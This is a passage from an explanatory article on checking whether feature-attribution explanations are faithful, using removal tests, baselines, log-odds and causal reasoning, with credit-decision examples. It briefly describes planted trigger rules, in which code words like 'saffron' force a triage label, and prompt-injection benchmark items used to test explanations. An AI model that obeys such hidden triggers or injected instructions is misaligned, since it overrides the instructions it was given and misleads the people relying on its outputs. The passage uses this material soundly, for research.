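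ROAR can also give a better score to an explanation that contains less information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred explanation heatmaps with a filter that used neither the model nor the image, so the blurring could not add information about the model. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because ROAR then removed solid patches instead of scattered pixels, which removes more of the picture's content. On bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area.

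Cai and colleagues found a further distortion in ROAR, which removes the inputs with the highest attributions first. Part of an object can receive a negative attribution because it is stronger evidence for another class. ROAR then leaves that part in the image, and the retrained model learns to recognise the object from it. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked inputs and removing the rest. The version that needs the least compute fine-tunes only the model's last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, and runs about 100 times faster than full retraining.

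In the smaller experiments, all three explanation methods did worse than random under ROAR. When a new test kept the top-ranked inputs instead of removing them, the method expected to win on theoretical grounds did best. This is only modest support for the new test, since nobody knew independently which explanations were right. But the test doesn't just reproduce expectations, because the same method did hardly better than random on a larger model.

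A more basic drawback of ROAR for auditing one credit decision is that it produces an accuracy figure for a whole dataset but no result for the individual applicant.

### How far the removal method changes the verdict

Two large comparisons held the explanations fixed and varied how the inputs were replaced. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, tested three removal methods, or "masking operators", on nine datasets of images, sounds and EEG recordings of brain activity. One operator sets the selected inputs to zero, and another fills them in from neighbouring values. The third, their own adversarial operator, searches for small changes to the whole input that most increase the model's error, then applies those changes only to the selected inputs. They removed the top-ranked inputs first, repeated the test with the lowest-ranked first, and scored each explanation method partly by the gap between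 the two accuracy curves.

They tested six kinds of input, such as image regions, sound frequencies and EEG time windows, and no explanation method ranked as the most faithful under all three operators for any of them. Zeroing and filling-in gave the same top method for four of the six, while the adversarial operator always gave a different one from both. Some of these disagreements may be noise. On images, the top two methods under the adversarial operator had gaps of 0.538 and 0.533, a difference far smaller than the variation across datasets and models. The disagreement was much larger on sound spectrograms, where plain gradients came first under filling-in with a gap of 0.657 but had a gap of only 0.003 under the adversarial operator, compared with 0.001 for a random ranking.

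Hsieh and colleagues also used random rankings to check the operators, since a random ranking should produce no gap. On EEG time windows, the gap was 0.126 under zeroing and 0.003 under the adversarial operator. The adversarial operator gave the most consistent rankings of explanation methods across the two removal orders in 30 of 48 configurations, compared with 10 for filling-in and 8 for zeroing.

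These results favour the adversarial operator, but it may have a bias of its own. A small worst-case change to an input moves the output roughly in proportion to the size of the slope, so an explanation that ranks inputs by the size of the slope has a built-in advantage. Such methods scored best under the adversarial operator for four of the six kinds of input.

The broader comparison, *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025), used five time-series datasets covering engine faults, fetal heart recordings and anomaly detection. It combined 12 attribution methods, including a random control, with 23 perturbation methods, or ways of replacing values. With five model types, five trained copies of each, two sizes of altered region and two removal orders, this meant altering each test sample 27,600 times. The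 study scored each combination from 0 to 1 for how widely and how consistently it separated relevant stretches from irrelevant ones.

For one type of network on one set of heart recordings, the best score any attribution method reached ranged from 0.003 to 0.81, depending on which values replaced the originals. Copying in the values from just before the altered stretch worked best for that network. For another network with similar accuracy on the same recordings, zero and the mean worked best. Šimić and colleagues infer that the right replacement depends on both the data and what the model learned to rely on.

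The best replacements, averaged over all settings, were zero, the mean, and a filter that keeps only sharp local changes. Smoothing did no better than inserting values a hundred times larger than any in the series, probably because it removes noise and leaves the trend that the models relied on. But on the anomaly data, these huge values were among the best replacements.

Šimić and colleagues recommend using several replacements and giving more weight to those under which the best attribution method scored well. This weighting makes sense for choosing among attribution methods, but it would mislead an auditor who is checking one explanation, because it gives the least weight to the replacements that produced null results. The auditor should choose several replacements in advance and report the result for each.

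### Fields that belong together

In tabular records, an auditor can easily create an impossible case by altering one field and forgetting the fields related to it. Before the check, the auditor should sort the fields into groups that have to change together.

The easiest links between inputs to find are formulas, because the lender's data documentation should list them. The debt-to-income ratio must change when income does, and credit use must change when the balance or the credit limit does. Columns can also be linked because they describe the same category, which software often stores as several yes-or-no columns. If housing status occupies three columns (rents, has a mortgage, owns outright), setting "rents" to zero leaves a renter with no housing status, and setting it to the average might produce a value such as 0.4, which no applicant can have. The auditor should change the columns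 together so that they show another category.

No exact formula links near-duplicate fields. Suppose the bank's record also counts accounts that have ever been overdue, and the 10-point penalty applies if either that field or the late-payment field shows a problem. Resetting only the applicant's late payments to zero leaves her score at 56, while clearing both fields lowers it to 46. To find groups of near-duplicates, the auditor can predict each field from the others across many records. A field that the others predict closely probably belongs in a group with them.

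Some combinations of values break a rule even though each value is normal on its own, such as more late payments in the past year than in the past two years. The auditor can write these rules down and reject any altered record that breaks one. For each remaining record, it helps to look for real applicants with similar values. If there are none, the model's score for that record deserves little trust.

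When fields are altered together, the result applies only to the group as a whole. If the explanation highlights only late payments, a 10-point fall after clearing both fields doesn't show that late payments caused it. Running the check on the single field as well as the group, and reporting both results, avoids overstating the finding.

### Size and direction

A tree model's score is flat between splits, so a small change to an input may have no effect. If the applicant's debt payments fall from $2,000 to $1,850 a month, her ratio drops from 48% to 44.4% and her score stays at 56. At $1,750 a month the ratio is 42%, the score is 36 and the bank approves her. A test that adds only small random noise, as PGI does, could show no dependence on the ratio even though a larger change to it would reverse the decision. An auditor who can inspect the trees can read the splits and choose test values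 on either side. An auditor with only query access can move the input in steps towards the reference value and record where the score jumps.

Very large changes may cross several splits whose effects cancel, or make the record unlike any in the training data. For a credit field, a sensible limit is the range found among real applicants with otherwise similar records. Altering too many inputs at once can also make the result less clear. When Šimić and colleagues enlarged the altered stretches from 2.5% to 10% of the series, the best score on one engine dataset fell by about 0.32. They suspect that the larger stretches included irrelevant values along with the relevant ones.

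The change must also go in a direction that could reverse the decision. Suppose a man who earns $70,000 pays $2,900 a month on his debts and has two late payments. His ratio is 49.7%, he scores 50, and the bank denies him because his income is too low for his debts. Resetting his income to the $60,000 average raises the ratio to 58% and leaves the score at 50. No cut in income could reverse this denial, because a lower income never reduces the score in this model. Raising his income to $85,000 lowers the ratio to 41% and the score to 30, and the bank approves him.

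The sign correction that Iselborn and colleagues use doesn't solve this problem, because it can't help when the score doesn't change and can't turn a denial into an approval. To test the man's decision, the auditor needs to set his income above $70,000 in the altered input.

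## Measuring the response

After settling the claim and the alteration, an auditor still has to decide which change in the output to record. Suppose a lender denies anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeds 0.20, and an applicant's probability is 0.40. Resetting her credit use to the average lowers the probability to 0.25. She is still denied, but her probability has moved three quarters of the way to the cutoff.

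### Flips, probabilities and log-odds

Besides the decision flip and the change in probability, an auditor can record the change in log-odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

For this applicant, the odds of default fall from two thirds (0.40/0.60) to one third (0.25/0.75). Halving the odds lowers the log-odds by 0.69. Many models, including logistic regression, add up evidence in log-odds and convert the total to a probability in the last step. In such a model, the same piece of evidence always moves the log-odds by the same amount, but how far it moves the probability depends on the starting point.

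Here are three applicants, with the same cutoff of 0.20:

| Applicant | Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.69 | Still denied |
| B | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.02 | −0.13 | Now approved |
| C | 0.989 | 0.943 | −0.046 | −1.69 | Still denied |

The alteration has the largest effect on A if the auditor measures probability, on B if they count flips, and on C if they measure log-odds.

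Flips matter most to applicants, but they depend as much on the distance to the cutoff as on the model's use of the input. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) object to them for this reason in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. A test that counts only changes in the top answer would detect a rise from 49% to 51% but miss a rise from 1% to 49%. They instead use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. With two answers, this equals the size of the change in either probability. With more than two, it can detect changes that leave the top answer's probability the same. For example, if a triage model moves from 60% urgent, 30% routine and 10% immediate to 60% urgent, 10% routine and 30% immediate, the distance is 0.20 even though the probability of "urgent" hasn't changed.

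*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports an audit of demographic bias in which the commercial model Jev answered "unknown" to 99.5% of ambiguous questions about people. Its answers therefore looked almost free of stereotypes, but the probabilities it gave to the other possible answers still leaned towards the stereotypes.

### Saturation

Applicant C's numbers come from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), which uses them to illustrate saturation. Two cues support a prediction, and removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8. The odds drop from about 90 to 1 to about 16 to 1, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. An auditor who ignored changes smaller than 0.05 would record a null result. If the probability had started at 0.70, the same drop in log-odds would have lowered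 it to 0.30.

Log-odds have the opposite weakness near zero. When a probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the log-odds fall by 2.3, which is more than C's loss, although no lender would care about the difference. Siegel and colleagues preferred their distance to a common logarithmic measure partly because their distance gives less weight to shifts between very small probabilities, which are unlikely to affect the answer. Delaunay limits the problem by treating every probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001 and every probability above 0.9999 as 0.9999.

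Rounding can also hide the loss. Mozo Quesada and colleagues note that Jev returns probabilities with two decimals. A reported 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, a range of 1.1 in log-odds, so the log-odds could fall by that much without changing the reported probability. The auditor should ask for unrounded probabilities or the raw scores behind them.

Switching from probability to log-odds won't fix a bad ranking of single inputs. Log-odds always rise with probability, so deleting words from a text one at a time gives the same ranking on either scale. In one of Delaunay's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.987 that a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech needed immediate care. Deleting any single word changed this by less than 0.01. "Droop" ranked second, with a drop of 0.007, and "glasses", from a remark that the patient wore them for reading, ranked third,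 with a drop of 0.005. In log-odds the drop for "droop" is about 0.4, which no longer looks negligible, but "glasses" still ranks third. The note contained several signs of a stroke, so the others remained whenever one was deleted, and only methods that delete words in combination moved "glasses" down the list.

### What log-odds gained and lost in Delaunay's audit

Delaunay tested seven typed decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The models have public weights and range from 0.4 to 27 billion parameters. The five benchmarks, with 300 cases each, cover logical relations between sentences, sentence pairs built to trap models that rely on shared words, emergency triage notes, prompt injections (inputs that try to override a system's instructions) and planted rules. Delaunay computed Shapley values from both the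 probabilities and the log-odds of the same model runs to compare the two scales.

On 100 ordinary texts, the choice of scale hardly mattered. Across six of the models, the log-odds version scored about 1% higher on comprehensiveness measured in log-odds, and the probability version scored 0.001 to 0.014 higher on comprehensiveness measured in probability. Neither difference was statistically significant.

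The planted rules gave a sharper comparison because Delaunay knew the right answer. Each case paired a routine medical note with an instruction to classify the note as immediate if it contained certain code words, such as "saffron", whatever the symptoms. OR rules required any one of two or three code words, and AND rules required both of two. Without a rule, the notes had a probability below 0.02 of being classified as immediate. Deleting one word at a time found only 64% of the code words in two-word OR rules and 66% in three-word ones, while Shapley values found 97% to 99% on either scale. With AND rules, every method found at least 96%.

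The scale made a difference when Delaunay tried to recover the rule itself, which takes a measure of how two words interact:

interaction = p(both words) − p(first only) − p(second only) + p(neither)

Suppose the model gives 0.99 when the rule applies and 0.01 when it doesn't. An OR rule yields 0.99 − 0.99 − 0.99 + 0.01 = −0.98, and an AND rule yields 0.99 − 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01 = +0.98. A negative interaction therefore indicates redundant words, and a positive one indicates words that work together. Delaunay averaged the interaction over every combination of the five top-ranked words, which took 32 model runs per case. A rule counted as recovered if both the pair of words and the sign were correct.

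| Planted rule | Evaluations | Recovered from probabilities | Recovered from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, two words | 81 | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| OR, three words | 80 | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| AND, two words | 79 | 100% | 91.1% |

Under OR rules, the output was usually saturated. On one model, 94% of these cases had a probability above 0.95. Delaunay attributes the weaker result for probabilities to this saturation, which made the true pair hard to tell from other pairs. Under AND rules, removing either word sends the probability close to zero, where log-odds magnify tiny fluctuations.

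An auditor doesn't know in advance which kind of rule a model follows. Delaunay addresses this by running the model four times (with both words, with each word alone and with neither) and checking the sign of the interaction. This gave the right sign in 98% to 100% of 64 trials on either scale. However, these trials started from the true code words, which an auditor would have to find first.

The evidence for the gains is limited, because the 81 evaluations of two-word OR rules used only 14 different notes. Delaunay tested the same notes on several models and in two question formats. There was also no gain on a conventional language model whose output was just as saturated. Neither scale was better in every case, so it is sensible to report the change on both, along with any flip.

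Delaunay also found several sources of measurement error. The software that ran the models computes a "confidence" figure from the probabilities and returns both, but the formula changed between two versions. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the older version gives a confidence of 0.632 and the newer one gives 0.844. An auditor who ran the original case before the update and the altered case after it would record a large change in confidence even though the model hadn't changed. Combining two questions in one request, instead of asking them separately, changed 15.2% of one model's multiple-choice answers.

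The wording of the question also affected the answers. When asked whether patients needed "immediate care", the larger models output "yes" for most who were urgent but stable. When Delaunay specified that only life-saving resuscitation counted, accuracy rose by 15 to 25 percentage points in the five larger models that produced answers to both versions. The original and altered cases therefore need to be run on the same software version, with the same questions sent in the same way.

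### Matched random baselines

Even a correctly measured change is hard to judge without a baseline. Deleting words in random order lowered one small model's probability by an average of 0.195 on Delaunay's sentence pairs, but by 0.056 on the triage notes. A fall of 0.15 would therefore be smaller than the random average on the sentence pairs but nearly three times the random average on the triage notes. A matched random baseline applies the same alteration to the same number of randomly chosen inputs, so the auditor can see how much of the change comes from altering anything at all.

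Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. It keeps the highlighted words, removes the rest and calculates how much of the model's score survives:

retention = ( s(highlighted words alone) − s(empty input) ) / ( s(full input) − s(empty input) )

The test then draws random sets with the same number of words and calculates the retention for each. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. Because the test keeps the highlighted words, it checks whether they are sufficient for the model's decision, not whether the decision depends on them.

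In Basu and Chakraborty's worked example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78. The explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", which alone give 0.72, and an empty input gives 0.50. Relative to that baseline, the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. The explanation beats 46 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%, which they call strong faithfulness.

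Their own formula for the p-value, the probability of doing this well by chance, is less impressive:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random sets)

Four of the 50 random sets did at least as well as the explanation, so p is 5/51, or about 0.10. For p to fall below the conventional 0.05, the explanation would have to beat at least 49 of the 50. If it kept beating 92% of random sets, more draws would only lower p to about 0.08.

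The phrase also has only five words, which form ten possible pairs, so 50 draws mostly repeat one another. A pair can rank no higher than first out of ten, so the p-value can't be below 0.10. Credit records have the same problem. If an explanation highlights one field out of 20, comparing it with the other fields can't give a p-value below 0.05, and testing every field is simpler than drawing at random. If it highlights two, there are 190 possible pairs, enough for a useful test.

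Basu and Chakraborty ran the test on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English tasks and two explanation methods. In each of 500 examples per task, they kept the 20% of words or word fragments that the explanation ranked highest. When they deleted the rest, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50%, meaning that random words usually did better than the highlighted ones. A few of those rates were 49%, close to chance, but the lowest was 29.5%.

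Even with the random baseline, the results depended on the removal method. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, one explanation method had a win rate of 86.4% when the other words were deleted and 42.6% when they were replaced with words from other examples, which changes the verdict from faithful to worse than random. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the win rates were 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with replacement. On long movie reviews, Llama 3.2 scored higher with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%).

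A random set should match the highlighted set in more than size. If an explanation highlights a solid region, the random regions should be solid too, because Song and colleagues found that removing scattered pixels does less damage. In a credit record, the auditor should draw whole groups of linked fields and give them the same kind of reference value as the highlighted fields.

The spread of the results also matters. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compared explanations with random orderings on 30 sales series. The explanation's order beat random order by a larger average margin when restoring inputs than when deleting them, but the evidence from restoring was weaker because the margin varied so much between series.

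### Repeat runs

A points formula returns the same score every time, but many language models generate text partly at random, and hosted models can vary even when they don't write text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested this by sending the same 50 requests twice to each of five hosted decision models. Four models made the same decision every time, and the fifth did so in 96% of cases. One model returned identical probabilities throughout. For the others, the probability moved by 0.007 to 0.039 on average, and by as much as 0.111 in one case. These shifts are smaller than applicant A's fall of 0.15, but the largest would be enough to flip the decision on applicant B without any alteration.

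The auditor should rerun the unaltered case several times and measure how much the output varies on its own. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that repeated baselines on triage questions differed by 1.1 percentage points on average, while the influences under test shifted answers by 15.0 points, or 14 times as much.

This noise has to be measured on the same kind of decision as the test. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an audit in which a clinical language model chose a different action in 8.7% of reruns with nothing changed. The figure was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled substances. A flip rate of 10% would be well above the noise for intensive care but below it for controlled substances.

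If the output is free text, the auditor also needs a way to compare answers. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) collect several answers to the original prompt and the same number to the altered one. They convert each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how similar the answers are within the original group and between the two groups. They then shuffle all the answers into two new groups many times, repeating the calculation each time. If the real grouping produces a bigger difference than nearly all the shuffled ones, the alteration probably changed the answers.

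A non-significant result means only that the test detected no difference in meaning on the chosen similarity score. When Rauba and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer a medical question as a comedian, the change was significant, with an effect size of 0.32. When they told it to answer as a child, the effect size was 0.27 and the change was not significant. These results are a poor basis for concluding that GPT-4 followed the first instruction but ignored the second.

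*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) proposes a stricter comparison, against rewordings that preserve the prompt's meaning. This suits text, where removing a highlighted phrase also changes the wording around it. If harmless rewordings change the answer as much as removing the phrase does, the result shows that the model is sensitive to wording and doesn't support the explanation.

### Positive controls

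A null result can mean that the model doesn't respond to the input, or that the check couldn't have detected a response. To distinguish the two, the auditor runs a positive control, which is the same check on a case where the input is known to drive the output. If that also gives a null result, the check is faulty.

Delaunay's planted rules can serve as positive controls, but only after someone confirms that the model follows them. The smallest model followed the rules on none of the multiple-choice questions and 7% of the yes-or-no questions. Deleting a code word would usually have left that model's answer unchanged, and the null result would have been correct. Delaunay therefore tested explanations only on cases where the model had followed the rule.

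Rauba and colleagues describe something similar for advice on heart disease. They changed some patients' cholesterol or diabetes details enough that medical guidelines would call for a different recommendation, and changed irrelevant details, such as names, for other patients. The auditor can then calculate how often the test detects the relevant changes and how often it raises a false alarm. But the guidelines only establish which changes should affect the advice, so if the test finds no response to a higher cholesterol level, the test may have missed the response or the model may have ignored the change.

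The controls in *ICE* are weaker. Basu and Chakraborty's known failures are explanations that highlight "a" and ignore words like "gorgeous". A human reader would find these explanations implausible, but that doesn't show that they are unfaithful, since Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in their own experiments. Their known successes are explanations that had already scored well under both removal methods.

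A bank's auditor can test the whole check by running it on a small scoring formula with known weights. This confirms that the software alters the right fields and reads the right output. To test the check on the bank's own model, the auditor can use an applicant whose value lies just above one of the model's splits. The effect in either control should be about as small as the one the auditor hopes to detect, because planted rules that move a probability from below 0.02 to above 0.95 can't show that the check would detect a change of 0.05.

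### What a null result can rule out

The claim the auditor wrote before the check should include the smallest effect that matters, such as a fall of 0.05 in the probability of default. A confidence interval then shows whether the check has ruled out that effect. Suppose the estimated average fall is 0.01. If the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.03, an average effect of 0.05 is unlikely. If it runs from −0.06 to 0.08, the check is inconclusive. Neither result is statistically significant, so reporting only "no significant effect" would not distinguish them.

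Young and Matthews report how large a difference their null results can rule out. They changed patients' race and sex in medical cases and compared the answers of a range of language models. For rated pain, they could rule out a gap of one point on a ten-point scale in every comparison. For decisions about opioids, one of their two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, and they write that the results show "no detected difference, not proof of none". They had not registered the analysis in advance, so a reader can't be sure they chose the one-point margin before seeing the data.

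Testing many inputs makes false positives likely. If an auditor tests 20 irrelevant fields at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025 here. A comparison with 50 random sets can't reach that threshold, since its smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or 0.02. The auditor would need at least 399 random sets. For repeated runs of a language model, a formula in Rauba and colleagues' paper implies that each of the 20 tests needs about 1.9 times as many runs as a single test would, to keep the usual 80% chance of detecting a given effect.

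These corrections also produce more null results. Basu and Chakraborty controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results, at 10%. In their tests of an older model, BERT, 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and explanation method had no significant examples. They used 100 random sets per example, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. If they applied the correction across the 500 examples in a typical dataset, at least 50 examples had to reach about that value before any counted, so a dataset with 40 excellent explanations would have scored zero. An auditor who treats a null result as evidence against an explanation should therefore report the uncorrected results as well.

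When the outcome is a flip, the limit is easy to calculate. Suppose an auditor alters the highlighted input for 60 applicants and no decision changes. If the true flip rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no flips in 60 independent cases would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so rates of 5% or more are unlikely. In general, the 95% upper limit after no flips in n cases is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 4.9% for 60 cases and close to 3/n for any large number. Getting the limit down to 1% takes 299 cases. Some researchers use a stricter, two-sided interval. Delaunay, for instance, found no false alarms among 150 harmless prompts and gives an upper limit of 2.4%, where the formula above would give 2.0%. On that basis, the limit for 60 cases is 6.0%.

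The calculation assumes that the 60 cases are independent draws from the population that the report describes. Sixty reruns of one application provide evidence about that application only, and 60 altered copies of ten applications provide less evidence than 60 separate ones. The applicants' distance from the cutoff matters just as much. If all 60 have a default probability above 0.60, resetting credit use may lower each probability by 0.15 without bringing any of them near the cutoff of 0.20. The upper limit of 5% would be correct for applicants like these, but it would provide almost no information about those just above the cutoff.

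## What an unchanged output shows

Suppose the auditor has measured everything well. The replacement value was realistic, the check recorded the score as well as the decision, a positive control worked, and resetting the applicant's credit use still changed nothing. It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. The explanation names credit use as a reason for the denial.
2. Resetting credit use leaves the output unchanged.
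3. So the model did not use credit use, and the explanation is wrong.

If the output stays the same when an input cited in the explanation is changed, it doesn't follow that the model didn't use that input. DeYoung and colleagues draw roughly that conclusion from a low comprehensiveness score, however, and one score for clinical decision systems labels such inputs "cited but unused".

### What the premises refute

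Write f(a, z) for the model's output, where a is the applicant's value for the highlighted input and z stands for all her other values. The check replaces a with another value, a′, and finds that

f(a, z) = f(a′, z)

An unchanged output refutes the claim that a was necessary for this output, given z, when the alternative is a′. To conclude that the model did not use the input, the auditor would need the output to stay the same for other replacement values and other combinations of the remaining inputs. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) counts an input as a "null feature" only if removing it makes no difference, whichever subset of the other inputs is present. With 20 inputs, there are 2¹⁹ (524,288) such subsets, of which the auditor has tested one.

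Whether the output changes also depends on the replacement value. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had language models rate how risky a prompt was and name the three risks that most influenced the rating. Swapping the top-named risk for a contrasting kind changed the rating in 71% of trials on average, compared with 31% when it was swapped for another example of the same kind. An auditor who used only the same-kind swap would have recorded many more unchanged ratings for the same explanations.

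### The case for the inference

There are still good reasons to make the inference. In ordinary speech, "the bank denied her because of her credit use" suggests that the bank would otherwise have approved her. Philosophers have built theories of causation on this idea. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces it from David Hume to David Lewis. Lewis held that one event depends on another if the first would have happened with the second and would not have happened without it.

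US discrimination law uses a similar "but-for" test to decide whether an employer acted "because of" an employee's sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that applying the test means to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An explanation-sensitivity check uses the same method.

The inference is valid for some models. If the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, then f(a, z) = g(a) + h(z). If changing a to a′ leaves one applicant's score unchanged, then g(a) = g(a′), and the same change would not affect any other applicant's score. Mueller, who writes about the internal components of neural networks, thinks that multiple causes of one effect usually add up there too, so removing any one of them measurably reduces the effect.

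An unchanged output does not show that the altered input played no causal role if a second input could sustain the output alone. Lewis, as Mueller notes, thought that counterfactual dependence was sufficient for causation but not necessary. The Supreme Court illustrates multiple causes with a car accident that happened both because the defendant ran a red light and because the plaintiff failed to signal. Either driver could have prevented the accident, so both failures pass the but-for test. If each failure had been enough to cause the accident without the other, neither would pass, and the accident would have no cause under the test.

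### OR rules and AND rules

Suppose the bank replaces its score with two rules. One denies anyone who uses more than 75% of their available credit, and the other denies anyone with two or more late payments. The woman from the first example uses 80% of her credit and has three late payments, so both rules apply to her. Together, the two rules form an OR rule, like some of those Delaunay planted. An AND rule would deny only applicants who met both conditions.

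| Application | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Denied | Denied |
| Credit use reset to 30% | Denied | Approved |
| Late payments reset to 0 | Denied | Approved |
| Both reset | Approved | Approved |
| Shapley value of each input | ½ | ½ |

For these Shapley values, a denial is 1 and an approval is 0, and the woman's baseline is an applicant with 30% credit use and no late payments. The input that changes second gets the full 1 under the AND rule, as with the bank's 30-point joint penalty, while the input that changes first gets it under the OR rule. Averaged over the two possible orders, each input gets ½ under both rules.

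Resetting one input at a time doesn't change the output under the OR rule but lowers it by 1 under the AND rule. Each input has a Shapley value of ½ under both rules, yet this test makes it look irrelevant under OR and decisive under AND. An unchanged output therefore doesn't contradict a Shapley value of ½.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) object to removal tests for this reason. When two inputs are active under an OR rule, the output changes only after the tester removes both, so the first one removed appears useless and the second appears to be solely responsible. An explanation would therefore get a worse early result than the model's behaviour justifies, whether it ranked credit use above late payments or the reverse.

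Khakzar and colleagues built the same redundancy into the input of a trained image classifier. They started with an image of random noise and optimised two small patches until either one alone produced the same score for a chosen class as both together. Extremal Perturbation, one of the explanation methods they tested, searches for the smallest region that preserves the output. It tended to highlight only one of the two patches, as its design would suggest. If an auditor covered the highlighted patch, the score would not change, even though that patch alone is enough to produce it. Some explanation methods drop one of two redundant inputs as unnecessary, so the inputs they select are prone to fail a removal check.

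Redundancy also explains why deleting one word at a time missed so many of the code words in Delaunay's OR rules.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient without the others. Mueller takes the standard example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, both rocks hit, and the bottle breaks. It would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. On a simple counterfactual account, then, neither rock broke the bottle, which is hard to believe.

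Preemption is a variant in which one cause produces the effect before the other can. If Suzy's rock arrives slightly before Billy's, it breaks the bottle and his hits nothing. Only her rock caused the break, yet the bottle would still have broken if she hadn't thrown it.

Both patterns can occur in a bank's software. Suppose one bank's program checks every rule and lists all those that apply. A second bank's program checks credit use first and stops as soon as a rule applies, so it never reaches the late-payment rule in the woman's case. The accurate explanation at the second bank is that she was denied because of credit use, not late payments. But resetting either input alone leaves her denied at both banks. The two programs make the same decision on every possible application, so altering the inputs cannot reveal which program a bank is running, and someone has to read the code or the log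 to find out.

Researchers have found components in neural networks, sometimes called backup heads, that take over when another component stops working. This behaviour is also called the hydra effect. Mueller classes it as preemption, while *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in neural network research, counts it as overdetermination. Mueller expects preemption to be easier to uncover, because a researcher can disable a component already known to matter and see whether a new one starts to affect the output. With overdetermination, there may be no known component to start from.

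These examples involve all-or-nothing effects, but the same problem can arise in models that produce continuous scores, as most do. Mueller accepts that partial causes are easier to find in these models, because if two inputs each push the score up, removing one should lower it at least a little. However, the combined effect can level off (saturation), so that the second input adds almost nothing. Researchers also usually set a minimum effect size and discard everything below it, which turns a continuous measurement into a yes or no, as a lender's cutoff does to a credit score.

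Mueller also acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet found true overdetermination, rather than additive effects, among the components of a large language model. This is a reason not to assume redundancy whenever a check gives a null result. This caution matters less for inputs, where redundancy can come from the data or the rules. For example, a medical note often mentions several signs of the same illness, and a credit record may contain near-duplicate fields.

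The same difficulty affects tests of written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deletes single steps from language models' reasoning and acknowledges that a model with redundant routes to the answer would look as if it did not rely on its reasoning. If k independent routes are each sufficient, deleting one step can disrupt at most one of them.

### Sufficient reasons

In research that explains decisions by logical proof, a sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. No value can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee, but two sufficient reasons for the same decision can differ in size. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also uses the term "abductive explanation" for a sufficient reason.

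If the bank adds income to its second rule, it denies anyone who uses more than 75% of their credit, and anyone with two or more late payments whose income is below $55,000. The woman earns $50,000, so her denial has two sufficient reasons. One is her credit use. The other is her late payments combined with her income, since neither would guarantee a denial alone. The two reasons are disjoint, meaning they share no inputs.

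Altering every input in one of these reasons can't reverse the denial. Suppose the auditor alters only the inputs in the reason "credit use". Late payments and income keep their original values, which guarantee a denial whatever the other inputs are, so the bank still denies her. The same argument works for any decision with two or more disjoint sufficient reasons, and for any replacement values.

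So a successful alteration must change at least one input in every sufficient reason. Conversely, if a set includes an input from every sufficient reason, the inputs outside it don't contain a complete one. Those inputs can't guarantee the decision, so some values for the inputs in the set will reverse it. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set. A smallest set of inputs whose alteration can reverse the decision is a contrastive explanation. The woman has two, one consisting of credit use and late payments, and the other of credit use and income.

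*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes this duality and reports that an input belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation. So if her late payments help to sustain the denial, there is some set of changes that includes them and reverses the decision, but would not reverse it if the late payments were left as they are. A check that changes one input at a time will miss this set whenever the contrastive explanation has more than one member.

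If sufficient reasons share an input, however, resetting that input alone can change the output. Suppose the bank denied people who had two or more late payments and either high credit use or a low income. Both reasons for the woman's denial would then include her late payments, so resetting those alone would get her approved.

### Correct reasons that change nothing

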